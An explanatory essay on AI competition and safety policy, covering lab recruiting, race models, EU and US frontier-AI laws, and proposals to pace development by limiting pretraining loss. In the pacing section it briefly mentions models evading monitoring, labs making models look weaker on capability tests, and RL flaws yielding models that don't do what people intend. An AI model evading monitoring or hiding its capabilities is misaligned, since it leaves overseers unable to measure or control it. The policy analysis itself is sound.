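People who fear advanced AI disagree about whether to help build it. Amodei argues for helping, on the grounds that careful companies can make others more careful by competing for staff. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field.

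Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. If he is right, getting rivals to match those standards does little to make up for speeding up the race.

The choice of lab and job matters. Suppose lab A would run a 20% risk of catastrophe if it won, lab B would run a 10% risk, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is then 15%. Suppose also that a group of cautious researchers would cut the risk at whichever lab they joined by one percentage point and raise its chance of winning to 55%. If they join lab B, the overall risk falls to about 14%. If they join lab A, it stays at almost exactly 15%, because their safety work only offsets the risk they add by making the more dangerous lab more likely to win.

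The overall risk would be 14.5% if the group made lab A safer but no faster, and 15.5% if they made it faster but no safer. A safety researcher at a careless lab could therefore do some good while an equally worried engineer there does harm. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because much safety research also makes models more useful.

The argument for refusing to work at a lab is strongest when the lab would struggle to find a replacement. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but the data company Palantir took over much of the work, so the protest affected Google more than the military.

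Refusing to work at a lab also keeps a person independent. Someone who works at one for years will make friends there, own its shares and get used to its risks, and may keep finding reasons to stay. A cautious person who joins could first write down what would make them leave and show the list to somebody outside the company.

### A minimum for every developer

If a rule binds all developers, none of them can gain speed by doing less than it requires. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-team race, both teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, which carries a 50% risk of disaster. If a law sets a minimum of 0.9, both choose 0.9 and the risk falls to 10%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.45, so both would vote for the law, although neither would adopt that minimum on its own.

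Several governments now have rules for frontier developers, though most of these rules are much weaker than the one in the model.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Document all models; test the most capable and reduce their risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
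| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Office can demand documents, examine a model and, in serious cases, ask a company to withdraw it from the market, according to the law firm WSGR. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. Mätzler reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for companies whose models pose the largest risks.

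The maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, so fines deter some companies more than others. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. That would deter a shortcut worth €2 billion if the chance of a fine were above about 22%. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million, so even a certain fine couldn't deter the same shortcut, though losing the whole European market might.

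Enforcement may be slow. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In July, it had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). After the EU fined Google in a separate competition case, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. Meta has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to comply, and Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the law, and Christoph expects companies that don't sign to get more questions.

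The two American state laws set a weaker common minimum than they appear to, because each company writes its own safety framework. A company that promises very little is less likely to be punished for breaking a promise than one that makes strict promises, so the laws could encourage vague ones. Their fines are also tiny compared with a shortcut worth $2 billion.

Both states also define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer. The laws still apply to any developer that has trained a larger model, but some of the duties they impose cover only models above that threshold. The EU presumes that a model is high-risk if its training took at least 10^25 operations, and it can classify other models as high-risk on different grounds. Any fixed threshold will go out of date as algorithms improve.

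No comparable federal law exists yet. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

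The FRONTIER Act is a separate bill that includes provisions on audits and transparency reports from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Amodei opposes a broad override of state laws and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

The closest thing to a national standard is a voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House is considering whether to make it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Unless the accord becomes binding, a signatory that falls behind can stop complying when compliance is expensive and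 matters most.

A common minimum can also be too strict. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which cutting corners makes a company faster but gives it a chance p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. Suppose an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast, and the final prize is much larger than any profit along the way. Two safe companies each expect half a prize in the time they take to finish one. Two unsafe companies finish 1.5 prizes in that time, so each expects 0.75 × (1 − p) of a prize. The companies are better off both being safe only if p is above one-third.

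In the model, an unsafe company that meets a safe one always finishes first, so unsafe behaviour spreads unless the risk of a setback is above about 78%. Regulation helps when the risk is between one-third and 78%. Above that range companies choose safety anyway, and below it regulation only slows them down. But the model counts only the competitors' welfare. If a setback also harms outsiders, as an AI disaster would, regulation is worth having at a much lower risk.

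### Slowing down together

Minimum safeguards may not be enough if nobody knows how to make the next generation of models safe. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that labs adopt common limits on progress, and cross each one only once they can better understand and monitor AI. One of his measures of progress was pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before and falls as models improve.

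凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan, replying for Anthropic in December, welcomed the idea but saw three problems with relying on loss. One is that loss doesn't reflect what models learn in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

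Companies could also cheat a limit on pre-training loss by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They think the limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down.

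Kaplan's last objection is that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) also reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that, according to Anthropic's response, labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Progress might then jump when the limit ended.

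Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure. A lab could also make a model look weak on a capability test by not trying very hard to bring out its abilities. External evaluators working inside the labs would make that more difficult.

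The proposals haven't visibly slowed anyone so far. METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Amodei's calls for a slowdown could still be sincere, because he wants the companies to slow down together. They might need the government's help to arrange that, since an agreement between competitors to delay their products could break competition law.

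Arms control shows how much verification matters. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty that let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. Even the missile treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Inspectors would also find it harder to judge a training run than to count missiles.

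Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about how long it should last. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that careful development can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that making the risks that small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an international agreement was serious, and then try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The two countries have so far taken only small steps, such as a hotline for reporting incidents.

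### When only the careful hold back

The usual objection to voluntary restraint is that it hands the lead to someone worse. The model by Armstrong and colleagues can be used to test this. In the table, one of the two labs now chooses its safety level on principle, while its rival either stays at 0.5 or picks the level that benefits it most.

| Careful lab's safety level | Risk of disaster if the rival stays at 0.5 | Risk of disaster if the rival adjusts |
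|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 27% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

The objection is correct that the less careful lab wins more often. A rival that stays at a caution level of 0.5 wins 88% of the time against a lab at 1.0. But the risk is still lower than if both labs had chosen 0.5, because the careful lab sometimes wins. Only the careful lab's last increase in caution, from 0.8 to 1.0, raises the risk slightly. If the rival adjusts its caution in response, restraint reduces the risk a great deal, because a lab facing a slower competitor can take more precautions.

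The objection therefore depends on how rivals respond, and they may not respond as they do in the model. If a lab holds back quietly, its rivals have no reason to relax. A lab also has less influence when it has many rivals instead of one, because they are still competing with each other.

Some people who work on AI safety worry that their own research could similarly make the eventual leader more reckless, if careful labs adopt each new safeguard and slow down while reckless ones ignore it. In the table, this is the careful lab's step from 0.8 to 1.0 against a rival that doesn't change. But the result depends on how much the safeguard slows the lab down. If it made the careful lab just as safe without slowing it down at all, the risk would fall from 43% to 38%. If the rival adopted it too and rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the risk would fall to 23%.

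Safety researchers can do the most good by reducing the burden of safeguards until even reckless labs want them. Where the burden can't be reduced that far, somebody has to require the safeguard. This is a good reason to spend more on policy, but not to spend less on research, because regulators can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented.

Strict rules might also push work elsewhere, as California's did when Uber moved its self-driving cars to Arizona. Rules that apply to everyone who sells in a market are harder to escape this way. The EU's rules cover models on sale in Europe wherever their developers are, so a company gains nothing by moving its offices, but it can still withhold the product. In 2024 Meta kept a new model that could process images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. That denied Europeans the model without making Meta build it differently.

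Rules on training and internal testing can't be enforced by denying developers access to customers, so they have to apply where the computers and researchers are. For now that is mostly the United States. Large data centres are hard to move, so a more serious worry than relocation is that Chinese developers would catch up. On cybersecurity, the best downloadable models are six to seven months behind the leaders. A one-month safety test would use up about a sixth of that lead, while a pause of several years would need China's agreement.
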